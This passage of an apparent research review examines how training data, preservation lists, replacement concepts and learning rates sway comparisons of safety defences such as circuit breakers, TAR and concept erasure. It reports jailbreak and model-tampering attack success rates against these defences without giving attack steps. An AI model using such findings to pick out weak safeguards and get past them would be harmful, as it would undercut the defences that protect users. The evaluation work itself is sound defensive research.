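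Another experiment suggests that much of the method's benefit comes from its datasets. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the same harmful and retain sets to recognise harmful internal states, and stopped the model's answer whenever the classifier detected one. They set its threshold so that it refused about as many harmless requests as the circuit-breaker model did. Over five tests on Llama 3, attack success averaged 32.6% without protection, 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The classifier thus achieved nearly nine tenths of the circuit breakers' reduction without changing the language model. With the same data, the new objective's advantage over the classifier was 3.7 points. The classifier's result somewhat overstates its protection because the attackers did not try to deceive it.

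### Comparisons with rivals trained on other data

Circuit breakers are now a common baseline for new safeguards. The ablation implies that a new safeguard could beat them by several points without a better objective. For example, leaving refusals out of its retain set might by itself lower its attack success rate by about two points. Its developers could detect this only by also measuring capability.

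The topics covered by the harmful training data can also affect the result. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model best resisted requests in the categories closest to its own training data. A method whose harmful training data is closer to the test would therefore have an advantage. Zou and colleagues removed harmful examples worded too similarly to their main test, but developers of rival methods may not do the same.

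In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general loss and proved that the circuit-breaker loss is a special case. Their loss also pushes harmful and harmless states apart and pulls the harmful ones together. They report that it improves on earlier defences of this kind, reducing the success rate of one powerful attack on Llama 3 from 29% to 5%.

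Their data differ from those of Zou and colleagues. They trained on 10,000 harmless examples from UltraChat and 10,000 harmful ones from two public collections that include jailbreak prompts. They also trained a small attack module to produce harmful states that are hard to tell from harmless ones. Plain harmful requests do not reveal the states a defence should target, and this module addresses that problem, as does the text that gets past refusal. A comparison with the released circuit-breaker model would therefore change both the loss and the harmful examples. The 24-point reduction is much larger than the spread in Zou and colleagues' ablation, but that ablation averages over other attacks, so it cannot show how much the data contributed.

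Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with circuit breakers in a separate test of refusal. Before fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 31.4% of the time with TAR and 1.4% with circuit breakers. After the attacks, the rates were 63.9% with TAR and 84.8% with circuit breakers. TAR's MT-Bench score of 6.3 benefited from 100 extra training steps on Magpie-Align, which they had added to improve its conversation. Two other methods in the same table started from different base models, Zephyr and Llama 2.

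Retraining the baseline is better than relying on a released model, but the new training data does not always match the original. *HARC* (2026) retrains circuit breakers so that the comparison is "on equal footing". It describes the training data as the original mixture, but the harmful examples come from WildJailbreak, a public collection, instead of the synthetic set that Zou and colleagues describe. *BarrierSteer* (2026) gives every baseline that needs training examples the same safe and unsafe responses as the new method. This removes differences in data between the methods, but it may still put circuit breakers at a disadvantage, because they depend on data selected for a particular purpose, and a dataset built for another method may lack such data.

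The length of training can matter too. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that circuit breakers needed longer training on its models than Zou and colleagues had suggested, so it used 500 steps instead of 150. At 150 steps, the baseline for the paper's own method would have been weaker.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

The broadest comparison with shared data is of unlearning methods. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods, including TAR and circuit breakers, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3. They gave each method the same 1,600 examples to forget and up to 1,600 WikiText examples to retain.

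Che and colleagues combined the removal of hazardous knowledge and the preservation of general ability in one score. They took the fall in hazardous-biology accuracy, subtracted the fall in general ability, and divided the result by the fall that would bring hazardous-biology accuracy down to chance. A method that reaches chance without reducing general ability scores 1. Conversation quality makes up half of the general ability measure, and two exams make up the rest.

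Circuit breakers came first with 0.96, just ahead of ELM with 0.95, and TAR came last with 0.09. TAR had removed the hazardous knowledge almost as well, but the model's conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and its text was often not fluent. TAR resisted the most effective tampering attack better than circuit breakers did. Its accuracy on hazardous knowledge rose only to 0.36, while that of circuit breakers rose to 0.66, close to the undefended model's 0.70.

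TAR's durability therefore seems real, but it is hard to separate from the damage to the model. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting a model with noise would also make it resistant to tampering.

The retain data may not have been equal for TAR. Che and colleagues included TAR's second public release among the candidates and reported the highest-scoring TAR model. That model's accuracy, 0.28 on hazardous biology and 0.54 on MMLU, is close to the public release's, so it may be that release. If it was instead one of the models they trained on WikiText, which contains no dialogue, the retain data could help explain why it converses poorly. The public release was trained on Magpie-Align, and Qi and colleagues measured its MT-Bench score at 5.3 out of 10.

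The shared data allow a firmer conclusion about circuit breakers, which can remove knowledge well with plain encyclopedia text as the retain set. Their success on this task therefore does not depend on the refusals and conversations that Zou and colleagues selected. They may still need those data to defend against jailbreaks, where the model has to keep refusing as well as answering.

Hossain and colleagues standardised the attacks and tests but not the training data. Their benchmark, TamperBench, measures whether models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering, and scores harmful answers from 0 to 1. They tested 21 models, including released versions of TAR and circuit breakers. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama 3, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was about 18% instead of 45%. Eight percentage points of that loss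 came from answers that were not in the requested format. Circuit breakers did not reduce harmfulness after tampering.

Hossain and colleagues also trained TAR themselves with its default settings. It lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama 3 chat model and had no effect on two others. They then tuned another implementation of TAR against a deliberately weakened attack. On the Llama 3 base model, tuning reduced the loss in MMLU-Pro accuracy from 0.13 to 0.07. On the chat model, it lowered harmfulness after the weakened attack from 0.39 to 0.22. The default settings had therefore made TAR look less effective and more damaging to accuracy than it needed to be, at least against that attack. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness remained at 0.82 or above with either set of settings.

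## Replacement concepts, preservation lists and negative prompts in image models

An image generator produces a picture for every prompt, unlike a language model, which can refuse to answer. Researchers who remove a concept from an image model therefore have to choose what it should draw instead. They also have to choose which concepts to preserve. In several papers, these choices change a method's scores by more than the difference between the new method and the best competing method.

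### How concept erasure works

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture emerges. At each step, a network uses the prompt and the current picture to predict the noise in that picture. Researchers change what a prompt produces by changing the noise the network predicts for it.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the loss that many methods share as

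$$\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{c_e}\big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\rVert_2^2\big] \;+\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\rVert_2^2$$

Here ε_θ(c) is the noise that the original model predicts for the text c, and ε_θ' is the edited model's prediction. c_e names the concept to erase, c_t names its replacement, and c_n is a neutral text such as "a photo" or an empty prompt.

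Suppose a developer wants to erase the English springer, a breed of spaniel, and chooses "dog" as the replacement. The frozen original model predicts the noise in a half-finished picture for the prompt "dog", and training moves the edited model's prediction for "English springer" towards that prediction. After enough steps, the prompt "English springer" produces some other dog. The second term of the loss penalises differences between the two models only on the neutral text, so pictures of other breeds may change as well.

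Faster methods skip the training and calculate new weights directly. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced the best-known of these, UCE, and used it to erase 100 artistic styles at once. It edits the matrices W that carry information from the prompt into the image network:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W+\Delta)C_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta C_0\rVert^2$$

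The columns of C₁ encode the concepts to erase, those of C_* encode their replacements, and those of C₀ encode the preservation list, which contains the concepts the edit should leave unchanged. The first term moves each erased concept to its replacement, and the second penalises any effect of the edit Δ on the preserved concepts. This problem has an exact solution, which takes about two seconds to compute for 100 celebrities.

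The word "anchor" has at least three meanings in this literature. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) use "target" for the concept to remove and "anchor" for its replacement. Bui and colleagues swap the two words, so "anchor" means the concept to remove. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) uses "anchors" for a bank of concepts to protect.

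### Seven replacements for the English springer

Bui and colleagues studied the choice of replacement concept using 25 concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The concepts form five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one main concept, such as the English springer, and four similar ones. To find the similar ones, they generated 500 pictures of each main concept and noted which other classes were often among an image classifier's top ten predictions. The Clumber spaniel was in the top ten for 315 of the 500 English springer pictures.

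They then erased one concept at a time and generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 concepts. A picture counted as correct if the right concept was among the classifier's top five guesses. They measured the damage as the drop in the share of correct pictures compared with the original model.

When Bui and colleagues used empty text as the replacement for the English springer, its score fell to zero. The scores of the four similar breeds also dropped sharply, but most other scores barely changed. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small shelter for church bells. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, and their scores fell whichever concept was erased.

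Next, they erased the same concept with seven replacements: a synonym, two close relatives, the general category, two unrelated concepts and empty text. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target concept least. This is unsurprising, since the original model draws nearly the same dog for "springer spaniel" as for "English springer". Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as empty text. Among the replacements that did erase the target, close relatives preserved other concepts best in all five groups. The Clumber spaniel, for example, was a good choice for the English springer.

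A likely reason is that turning one spaniel into another requires only a small change to the weights. Using "dog" as the replacement damaged the similar breeds, although Bui and colleagues had expected it to work well for the same reason. General categories also made erasure slightly weaker in three of the groups.

The scoring may understate how well closely related replacements erase a concept. If the edited model draws a perfect Clumber spaniel, the classifier may still include "English springer" in its top five predictions, and the picture counts as a failed erasure. A replacement as different as a truck does not have this problem.

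### Choosing replacements automatically

Picking a related concept by hand is slow when there are many concepts to erase, so Bui and colleagues proposed AGE, a method that searches for one during training. For each erased concept, AGE takes the 100 most similar entries from a word list, finds the mixture of them that makes the loss largest, and then trains the model to reduce the loss for that mixture. A synonym gives a low first term because the model's outputs for it and the erased concept are already similar. A closely related concept gives a high second term because erasure disturbs it most. AGE also uses the mixture in place of the neutral text in the second term, so it changes both the replacement and the preserved concept.

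In the main test, Bui and colleagues erased five easily recognised ImageNet classes and checked five others. After AGE, the classifier recognised the preserved classes in 95.6% of pictures. The next best method, AP, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, scored 79.9%. The two were almost level on erasure, at 95.7% for AGE and 96.1% for AP.

The result depends heavily on the word list.

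| Word list for AGE | Pictures without the erased class | Preserved classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 49,408 tokens from the text encoder | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Similar objects suggested by ChatGPT | 41.8% | 96.5% |

ChatGPT's suggestions preserved other classes best but mostly failed to erase the target class. For "church", the search returned words such as "chapel" and "shrine", which produce images of almost the same building. This agrees with the earlier finding about synonyms.

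Bui and colleagues used the ImageNet names in their main test of objects. This list includes the five classes they used to measure preservation, so AGE could in principle protect the test classes directly, although it searches only the 100 names nearest to each erased concept. With common English words instead, AGE would still have preserved about five points more than AP but erased about eight points less. These differences are approximate because the scores come from separate experiments.

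The list mattered even more when Bui and colleagues erased all 25 concepts at once and tested 75 others. ESD, an older baseline method, erased 78.3% and preserved 72.1%. AGE with common English words scored 80.2% and 73.9%, about two points better on each. With ImageNet names, it preserved 91.8% but erased only 65.6%. Nearly all of AGE's lead over ESD in preservation therefore came with the ImageNet list. Erasure may have fallen because that list also contains the other concepts being erased, so the search can replace one spaniel breed with another that is also meant to be erased.

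In their main comparison, Bui and colleagues did not include an older method that used a closely related concept as its fixed replacement. Such a run would show how much of AGE's 15.7-point lead comes from its search and how much from avoiding generic replacements such as empty text.

### Replacing 100 celebrities

Sun and colleagues provide a second test of the replacement. Their method, OCE, multiplies each layer's weights by a rotation instead of adding a correction. A rotation preserves the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, which Sun and colleagues argue are important for picture quality.

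They erased 100 celebrities and used a face-recognition program to check 500 pictures of these people and 500 pictures of 100 others. If a is the share of erased celebrities that the program still recognises and r is the share of the others that it recognises, the combined score is

$$H=\frac{2}{\frac{1}{1-a}+\frac{1}{r}}$$

This is a harmonic mean, so a method has to both erase and preserve well to score highly. Sun and colleagues tried five replacements.

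| Replacement | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 4.3% | 91.6% | 93.6 |
| "Cat" | 4.2% | 92.2% | 94.0 |
| "Car" | 4.5% | 94.7% | 95.1 |
| "Person" | 3.9% | 94.5% | 95.3 |
| "Celebrity" | 3.4% | 94.4% | 95.5 |

The nearest rival, SPEED, scored 93.7. OCE led it by 1.8 points with "celebrity" as the replacement but would have trailed it by 0.1 points with empty text, so the choice of replacement alone can account for OCE's lead.

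What makes a replacement good is less clear. Bui and colleagues found that unrelated concepts behave like empty text, and "cat" fits this pattern, but "car" did almost as well as "person". The 2.5-point difference in preservation between "cat" and "car" could be due to chance, because with 500 pictures the sampling error on each recognition rate is about one percentage point.

"Person" may also be less closely related to a celebrity than it seems. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a model's internal response to a concept is to its response to the replacement, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. For 50 celebrities, the average similarity to "person" was 0.48, compared with 0.37 for randomly chosen object names. The gap was much larger for 50 artistic styles, which averaged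 0.65 for a generic painting prompt and 0.34 for random objects.

The choice of replacement had less effect on OCE's lead when Sun and colleagues erased single objects, such as airplanes and cats. Over five classes, OCE scored 95.2 with empty text, 96.0 with random replacements and 97.0 with hand-picked ones. MACE, the best rival on these classes, scored 94.2, so OCE would have led with any of the three.

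Several other settings matter as much as the replacement concept in the celebrity test. OCE has separate weights for erasure, general text and the preservation list, and changing the weight for erasure or for the preservation list could lower its combined score to 93.7 or less. For example, the erasure weight that Sun and colleagues chose for 50 celebrities gave 93.7 with 100 celebrities. They ran the rival methods with the default settings from each method's public code.

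The objective made a larger difference than the replacement. OCE treats the erased celebrities as a group instead of matching each one to the replacement separately. A version that matched them one by one scored 3.8 points below the full method, at 91.7. This gap may overstate the benefit if Sun and colleagues tuned the weights only for the full method. Still, it is better evidence for the objective than the 1.8-point lead over SPEED, because the two versions share the same replacement and preservation list.

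### Who is on the preservation list

A preservation list is the image-model counterpart of a retain set. Its contents are especially important when researchers test the same concepts it lists.

Later papers reuse a celebrity test from *MACE* (2024), a method that trains a small added module for each unwanted concept and then combines the modules. In the test, researchers erase up to 100 celebrities from a model and check whether it can still draw 100 others. Li and colleagues adapt this procedure for SPEED, erasing 10, 50 or 100 celebrities, and Sun and colleagues follow their version.

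Sun and colleagues print both lists of names. OCE uses all 100 celebrities on the preservation list in its edit, and they appear to be the same 100 people whose pictures measure preservation. If so, the test shows that the model preserves people on the list, but not that it preserves anyone else. Raising the weight on the list from 1 to 3 increased recognition of the celebrities to be preserved from 89.6% to 94.4%, and recognition of the erased ones from 1.8% to 3.4%.

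OCE's test of general picture quality has a similar overlap. The method protects the average of all the words in about 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and Sun and colleagues then measure quality on COCO captions. They compare pictures from the model before and after the edit using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of pictures are more alike. Without the caption data, OCE's FID in the 100-celebrity test rose from 18.3 to 22.8, worse than SPEED's 18.4. Its combined score on celebrities fell to 93.8, almost level with SPEED.

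Chatthee and colleagues designed a stricter test for their own method, Push–Pull. They erased four celebrities, including Barack Obama and Rihanna, with "person" as the replacement, and measured the effect on 50 others. No method could use those 50 people during training. Methods that need a preservation list used the replacement concept instead. Chatthee and colleagues chose Push–Pull's settings on twelve celebrities who do not appear in the final test.

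This removes the overlap, but it also gives methods such as UCE a one-word preservation list, although they are designed for users to name the concepts to protect. A list of 50 celebrities who are not in the test set would be fairer to these methods and would still avoid the overlap. Push–Pull had another advantage because Chatthee and colleagues tried 30 combinations of two of its settings on the validation set. For the older methods, they used recommended settings and varied only the erasure strength, if the method had that setting.

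The 50 celebrities in the Push–Pull test come from MACE's lists, and all of them are also on OCE's preservation list. Running OCE on this test with its published list would therefore mean testing it on people it is set to preserve.

### Refining the list in SPEED

UCE's loss allows some damage to the concepts on the preservation list if this improves erasure, whereas SPEED permits only edits Δ that leave those concepts unchanged (ΔC₀ = 0). These edits lie in the null space of the list.

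A longer preservation list can make SPEED less effective. Each new concept that is not a combination of the others removes one direction in which the weights can change. When too few directions remain, SPEED must allow edits that slightly disturb the listed concepts, which weakens the protection for all of them.

Li and colleagues therefore shorten the list. They first calculate the edit that would erase the unwanted concept without protecting any others, and measure how far it would move each listed concept. They keep only the concepts that would move more than average. Then they add slightly altered copies of these, chosen to produce similar pictures.

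Their ablation erased Van Gogh's style and measured FID on four other painters.

| Version | Average FID on other painters |
|---|---|
| Null-space edit with the full list | 50.4 |
| With two fixed parts of every prompt also protected | 48.2 |
| With the shortened list | 38.0 |
| With random variations added to the list | 32.6 |
| With the selected variations instead (final version) | 29.4 |

UCE's average in the same test is 44.5. The null-space edit alone would have done more damage than UCE, and SPEED's 15.1-point lead appears only after Li and colleagues refine the list. They present this refinement as their main contribution, so it is not a hidden confound, but it would be a mistake to credit the null-space constraint with the improvement.

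UCE might also benefit from a shorter list, though probably by less, since its formula does not run out of permitted directions in the same way. UCE also barely erased Van Gogh's style. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 28.8 to 28.1 with UCE and to 26.3 with SPEED. UCE's FID would probably be worse if it erased the style as thoroughly as SPEED did.

### The same baselines in two papers

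Published scores for older methods in this area are unreliable, even when the test is nominally the same. Li et al. and Sun et al. both report results for erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Combined score in Li and colleagues | Combined score in Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 34.6 | 53.7 |
| MACE | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| SPEED | 89.6 | 93.7 |

Part of the difference comes from the test. The face-recognition program recognised the preserved celebrities in 89.7% of the original model's pictures in the first paper and 97.5% in the second, so every method could score higher in the second paper. This could explain the rise of about four points for MACE and SPEED.

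It cannot explain the results for UCE, which failed in opposite ways in the two papers. In the first, UCE erased all 100 celebrities but left only 20.9% of the others recognisable. In the second, the program still recognised 58.7% of the erased celebrities and 76.8% of the others. Different weights on the two parts of UCE's loss, or different preservation lists, could produce this difference. Copying UCE's score from one paper into the other would introduce an error of 19 points, about ten times OCE's lead over SPEED.

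### A bank of protected concepts

Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, needs no replacement concept and does not change the model's weights. It builds on AdaVD, which works during image generation. AdaVD records the internal vector t that the unwanted concept's name produces, then subtracts the part of each prompt's vector that points in the direction of t. A gate turns the subtraction off when the prompt does not resemble the unwanted concept.

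The trouble is that the vector for Bruce Lee includes features that other people share, such as having a face. CARE therefore changes the direction of the subtraction to

$$d=\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

where B holds the vectors of M protected concepts and γ controls how strongly they influence the result. As an invented example with two numbers, let t = (3, 1), where the first number stands for faces in general and the second for Bruce Lee in particular. Suppose the protected concepts have an average squared value of 4 on the first and 0 on the second. With γ = 0.2, d is (3/4.2, 1/0.2), or about (0.7, 5). CARE now subtracts mostly what is particular to Bruce Lee.

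The choice of protected concepts has a large effect. Upman and colleagues tried several banks of these concepts while erasing Bruce Lee. They measured erasure by the CLIP score and preservation by the FID of pictures of Tom Cruise, with lower being better for both.

| Version | CLIP score, Bruce Lee | FID, Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVD, without a bank | 18.95 | 11.72 |
| CARE, bank kept separate from the target | 17.19 | 6.53 |
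| CARE, bank of related concepts | 22.88 | 9.98 |

CARE beat AdaVD by 1.76 points on erasure with the separate bank but lost by 3.93 with the bank of related concepts. In language models, by contrast, retain data close to the forgotten topic often helped. Upman and colleagues explain CARE's loss by saying that a bank too similar to Bruce Lee protects the features CARE should remove. In the example above, people who resemble him would also have high values on the second number, and CARE would shrink it along with the first. CARE's advantage in preservation is more robust, since it stayed ahead of AdaVD even with the related bank.

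The size of the bank mattered much less. With 2 to 10 protected concepts, the CLIP score stayed between 16.44 and 17.96 and the FID between 5.72 and 6.53, better than AdaVD in every case. At very low values of γ (0.05 and 0.10), however, the CLIP score was about 30, close to that of the unedited model, so CARE had erased almost nothing. All these figures come from a reduced test with one random seed.

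| Change | Score | Within-method spread | Headline gap on that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues: word list, five classes erased | Preserved classes recognised | 85.4–96.5% | 15.7 points over AP |
| Bui and colleagues: word list, 25 concepts erased | Preserved concepts recognised | 73.9–91.8% | 19.7 points over ESD |
| Sun and colleagues: replacement for celebrities | Combined score | 93.6–95.5 | 1.8 points over SPEED |
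| Li and colleagues: refinement of the list | FID on other painters | 29.4–48.2 | 15.1 points over UCE |
| Upman and colleagues: contents of the bank | CLIP score, Bruce Lee | 17.19–22.88 | 1.76 points over AdaVD |
| Upman and colleagues: size of the bank | CLIP score, Bruce Lee | 16.44–17.96 | 1.76 points over AdaVD |

The spread exceeds the gap for OCE's replacement, SPEED's list and the contents of CARE's bank. But in every row the researchers varied the new method's data. The results show that the new method could have lost its lead with worse data, but not that the older method could have caught up with better data. To test that, someone would have to give UCE a refined list, or give ESD a closely related concept as its replacement.

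### Negative prompts

The cheapest way to suppress a concept is a negative prompt, which requires neither training nor changes to the weights. It relies on guidance, a standard technique for making pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with a second text n, and combines the predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(n)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(n)\big]$$

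The guidance scale s is usually 7.5. The negative prompt n is normally empty, and the formula exaggerates whatever the prompt adds to a picture. If a user sets n to "Snoopy", the result is 7.5 times the prediction for the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction for Snoopy, so each step moves the picture away from Snoopy.

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues proposed in 2023 to suppress inappropriate content, keeps the empty text and subtracts a separate term:

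$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon_\theta(u)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing))\big]$$

Here ∅ is the empty text and u describes the unwanted content. The weight μ is zero in parts of the image that are not developing towards that content. A user has to choose the wording of u, the strength of the correction, the threshold at which it applies and the step at which it starts.

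ESD makes a related correction permanent by fine-tuning the model so that its prediction for the unwanted concept moves away from what the original model would draw. In the shared erasure loss, this amounts to replacing the concept with a point on the opposite side of the empty text from it, and the distance to that point is another setting.

The wording of a negative prompt is auxiliary data, like a replacement concept. To suppress Snoopy, one could write only his name, or add "beagle", "cartoon dog" and "Peanuts". The longer text might catch more pictures of Snoopy but also alter more pictures of other dogs. Upman and colleagues use negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion as baselines, and copy the scores from the AdaVD paper. They do not give the text used for either baseline, so a reader cannot tell whether the two used the same words.

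| Method, erasing Snoopy | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, Pikachu | FID, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.5 | – | – |
| Negative prompt | 23.7 | 52.4 | 67.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27.8 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| CARE | 19.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

The same comparison indirectly tests wording, because the list of characters to erase grows from Snoopy alone to Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. If the negative prompt named every character on the list, the longer text made Snoopy's CLIP score slightly worse, from 23.7 to 24.3, and raised Pikachu's FID from 52.4 to 64.8. These changes are too small to close the gap to AdaVD, but describing a single character differently could still have a larger effect.

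The scores for Safe Latent Diffusion are harder to interpret. Adding Mickey Mouse to the list did not suppress him, as his CLIP score went from 26.5 to 26.7. Adding Melania Trump did suppress her, with a score of 25.5 compared with about 29 when the method was erasing someone else. The text, strength or threshold may have been unsuitable for Mickey Mouse.

The FID figures also exaggerate how much a negative prompt harms other concepts, because FID rises whenever the edited model generates a different picture, even if the new one is just as good. With the negative prompt for Snoopy, the CLIP score of dog pictures fell only from 24.3 to 23.9, and that of Pikachu pictures hardly changed. The model was still generating pictures of dogs and Pikachu.

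A plain negative prompt alters every picture because it replaces the empty text regardless of what the user asks for. AdaVD and CARE have a gate that leaves unrelated prompts almost untouched. A negative prompt that applied only to requests resembling Snoopy would presumably have a much lower FID on dogs and legislators, but the comparison does not include one. The large difference in preservation may therefore come mostly from the gate rather than from what each method subtracts.

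## Shared training settings in multimodal unlearning

Shared settings can favour one method over another, as with the optimizers Lion and AdamW. The most direct test of this in unlearning uses multimodal models, which read images as well as text.

### The GEMMU benchmark

Chew, Lu and colleagues introduced the GEMMU benchmark in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* and used it to re-evaluate nine unlearning methods. It covers 139 real concepts (people, landmarks, car brands and fruits) that models learned in their original training. The model should forget some of these concepts and retain the rest. Each concept has five training images, and the test uses new images and reworded questions. Half of the scores come from questions about a picture, and half from text-only questions that name the concept.

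The overall score is the average on concepts to keep minus the average on concepts to forget, so a model scores about zero if it has forgotten either nothing or everything. Before unlearning, the score was −3.8 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and −1.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the two models in the study.

### KL Min and RMU

The key experiment compares KL Min, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal states. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, write out both losses for multimodal models. With λ as the weight on each retain term, they are

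$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL Min}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert_2^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Here x is a question with or without an image, and L_KL is the KL retain loss, which penalises changes to the output probabilities on retain data. In RMU, h is the internal state at one chosen layer, u is a random vector of length 1, and c sets how far along u the target lies.

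The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the two forget terms need different amounts of movement. KL Min's forget term lowers log p, where p is the probability the model gives a one-word answer. The slope of log p with respect to the model's raw score for that word is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Forgetting therefore starts slowly for facts the model knows well and then speeds up. The term has no minimum, so forgetting doesn't stop on its own.

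The slope of RMU's loss is proportional to the distance between the current state and the target, so it is steepest at the start and falls to zero as the state reaches the target. RMU also only has to change the states at an early layer (the seventh, in GEMMU), and every later layer builds on those states. A small learning rate can therefore be enough for RMU while KL Min is still on the flat part of its loss.

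This explanation is an inference from the formulas, since Chew and colleagues compared scores rather than gradients. Some optimizers, such as Adam, rescale gradients, which reduces differences in slope, but the weights may still have to move further for one method than for the other.

### One comparison, two winners

Chew and colleagues applied RMU and KL Min to LLaVA at two learning rates, using the same settings for both methods. At 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. A benchmark that used only one of these rates would have shown a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on the rate.

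The higher rate gives the fairer comparison, though, because Chew and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method on LLaVA and found 0.00005 for both. In the final benchmark, KL Min scored 34.0 and RMU scored 17.9. If KL Min's score stayed near the original −3.8 at the lower rate, the learning rate alone raised it by about 38 points, more than twice KL Min's lead over RMU.

KL Min's lead also depends on the mix of questions. On picture questions alone, RMU scored 37.2 and KL Min 15.6. On text questions, KL Min scored 52.4 and RMU −1.4, because RMU stopped the model from recognising a concept in pictures but left most of its knowledge intact when a question named the concept.

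### What earlier benchmarks did

Chew and colleagues classified eight earlier multimodal benchmarks by how their developers chose settings, and checked the released code when a paper did not include this information.

| Practice | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration for all methods | MMUBench, MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR, UMU-Bench, OFFSIDE | 5 |
| Settings for each method | FIUBench, PEBench | 2 |
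| Not listed | PULSE | 1 |

Identical settings are also common in comparisons of preference training.

It is unclear whether PEBench used the same settings for every method. The table in GEMMU's paper lists it under per-method settings, but the introduction cites it as an example of a benchmark with identical settings. *PEBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a single learning rate (0.00001), batch size and training length, but also says that it followed each method's original implementation as closely as possible. If PEBench used one configuration, the count rises to six of eight.

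PEBench's results also suggest that its settings were too strong for one of its tasks, which was to make a model forget 20 invented people. All six methods removed at least 98.9% of the target identities, but recognition of the other people fell from 97.5% to 21.5% with GADiff, which earlier papers also call GradDiff, and to 10.4% or less with the other five. Xu and colleagues credit GADiff's advantage to its balance of forget and retain losses. With gentler settings, the other methods might have preserved more recognition, and the ranking could have been different.

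If KL Min, one of those five methods, ran at the stated learning rate of 0.00001, it erased nearly everything at a rate that had no visible effect on LLaVA in GEMMU. This is likely because Xu and colleagues had used fine-tuning to teach the model about its invented people. When Chew and colleagues tested NPO, knowledge of fine-tuned facts dropped sharply within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), while knowledge of facts from pre-training faded much more slowly. A suitable learning rate therefore depends on what the model has to forget as well as on the loss.

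### The ranking after a search for each method

For their main results, Chew and colleagues tuned settings separately for each method and model. The table gives the resulting scores, averaged over GEMMU's six measures, and the learning rates they chose. An asterisk means the chosen rate was the highest they tried.

| Method | Score on LLaVA | Score on Qwen | Rate on LLaVA (×10⁻⁵) | Rate on Qwen (×10⁻⁵) |
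|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADiff | 60.9 (1st) | 53.6 (2nd) | 5* | 1* |
| IDK | 34.4 (2nd) | 31.4 (3rd) | 20* | 20* |
| KL Min | 34.0 (3rd) | 0.6 (7th) | 5* | 2* |
| SCRUB | 31.1 (4th) | 59.0 (1st) | 10* | 10* |
| RMU | 17.9 (5th) | 31.3 (4th) | 5* | 5* |
| MANU | 4.2 (6th) | 21.6 (5th) | – | – |
| LLMU | 1.6 (7th) | 1.2 (6th) | 5 | 2 |
| GA | 0.0 (8th) | −0.6 (8th) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| NPO | −0.1 (9th) | −1.2 (9th) | 1 | 1* |

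The two winners, GADiff and SCRUB, are among the older and simpler methods. SCRUB moves the model's output probabilities away from the original model's on forget examples and towards them on retain examples. MANU, a newer method that removes selected neurons, had beaten GADiff on MLLMU-Bench but finished well behind it here on both models.

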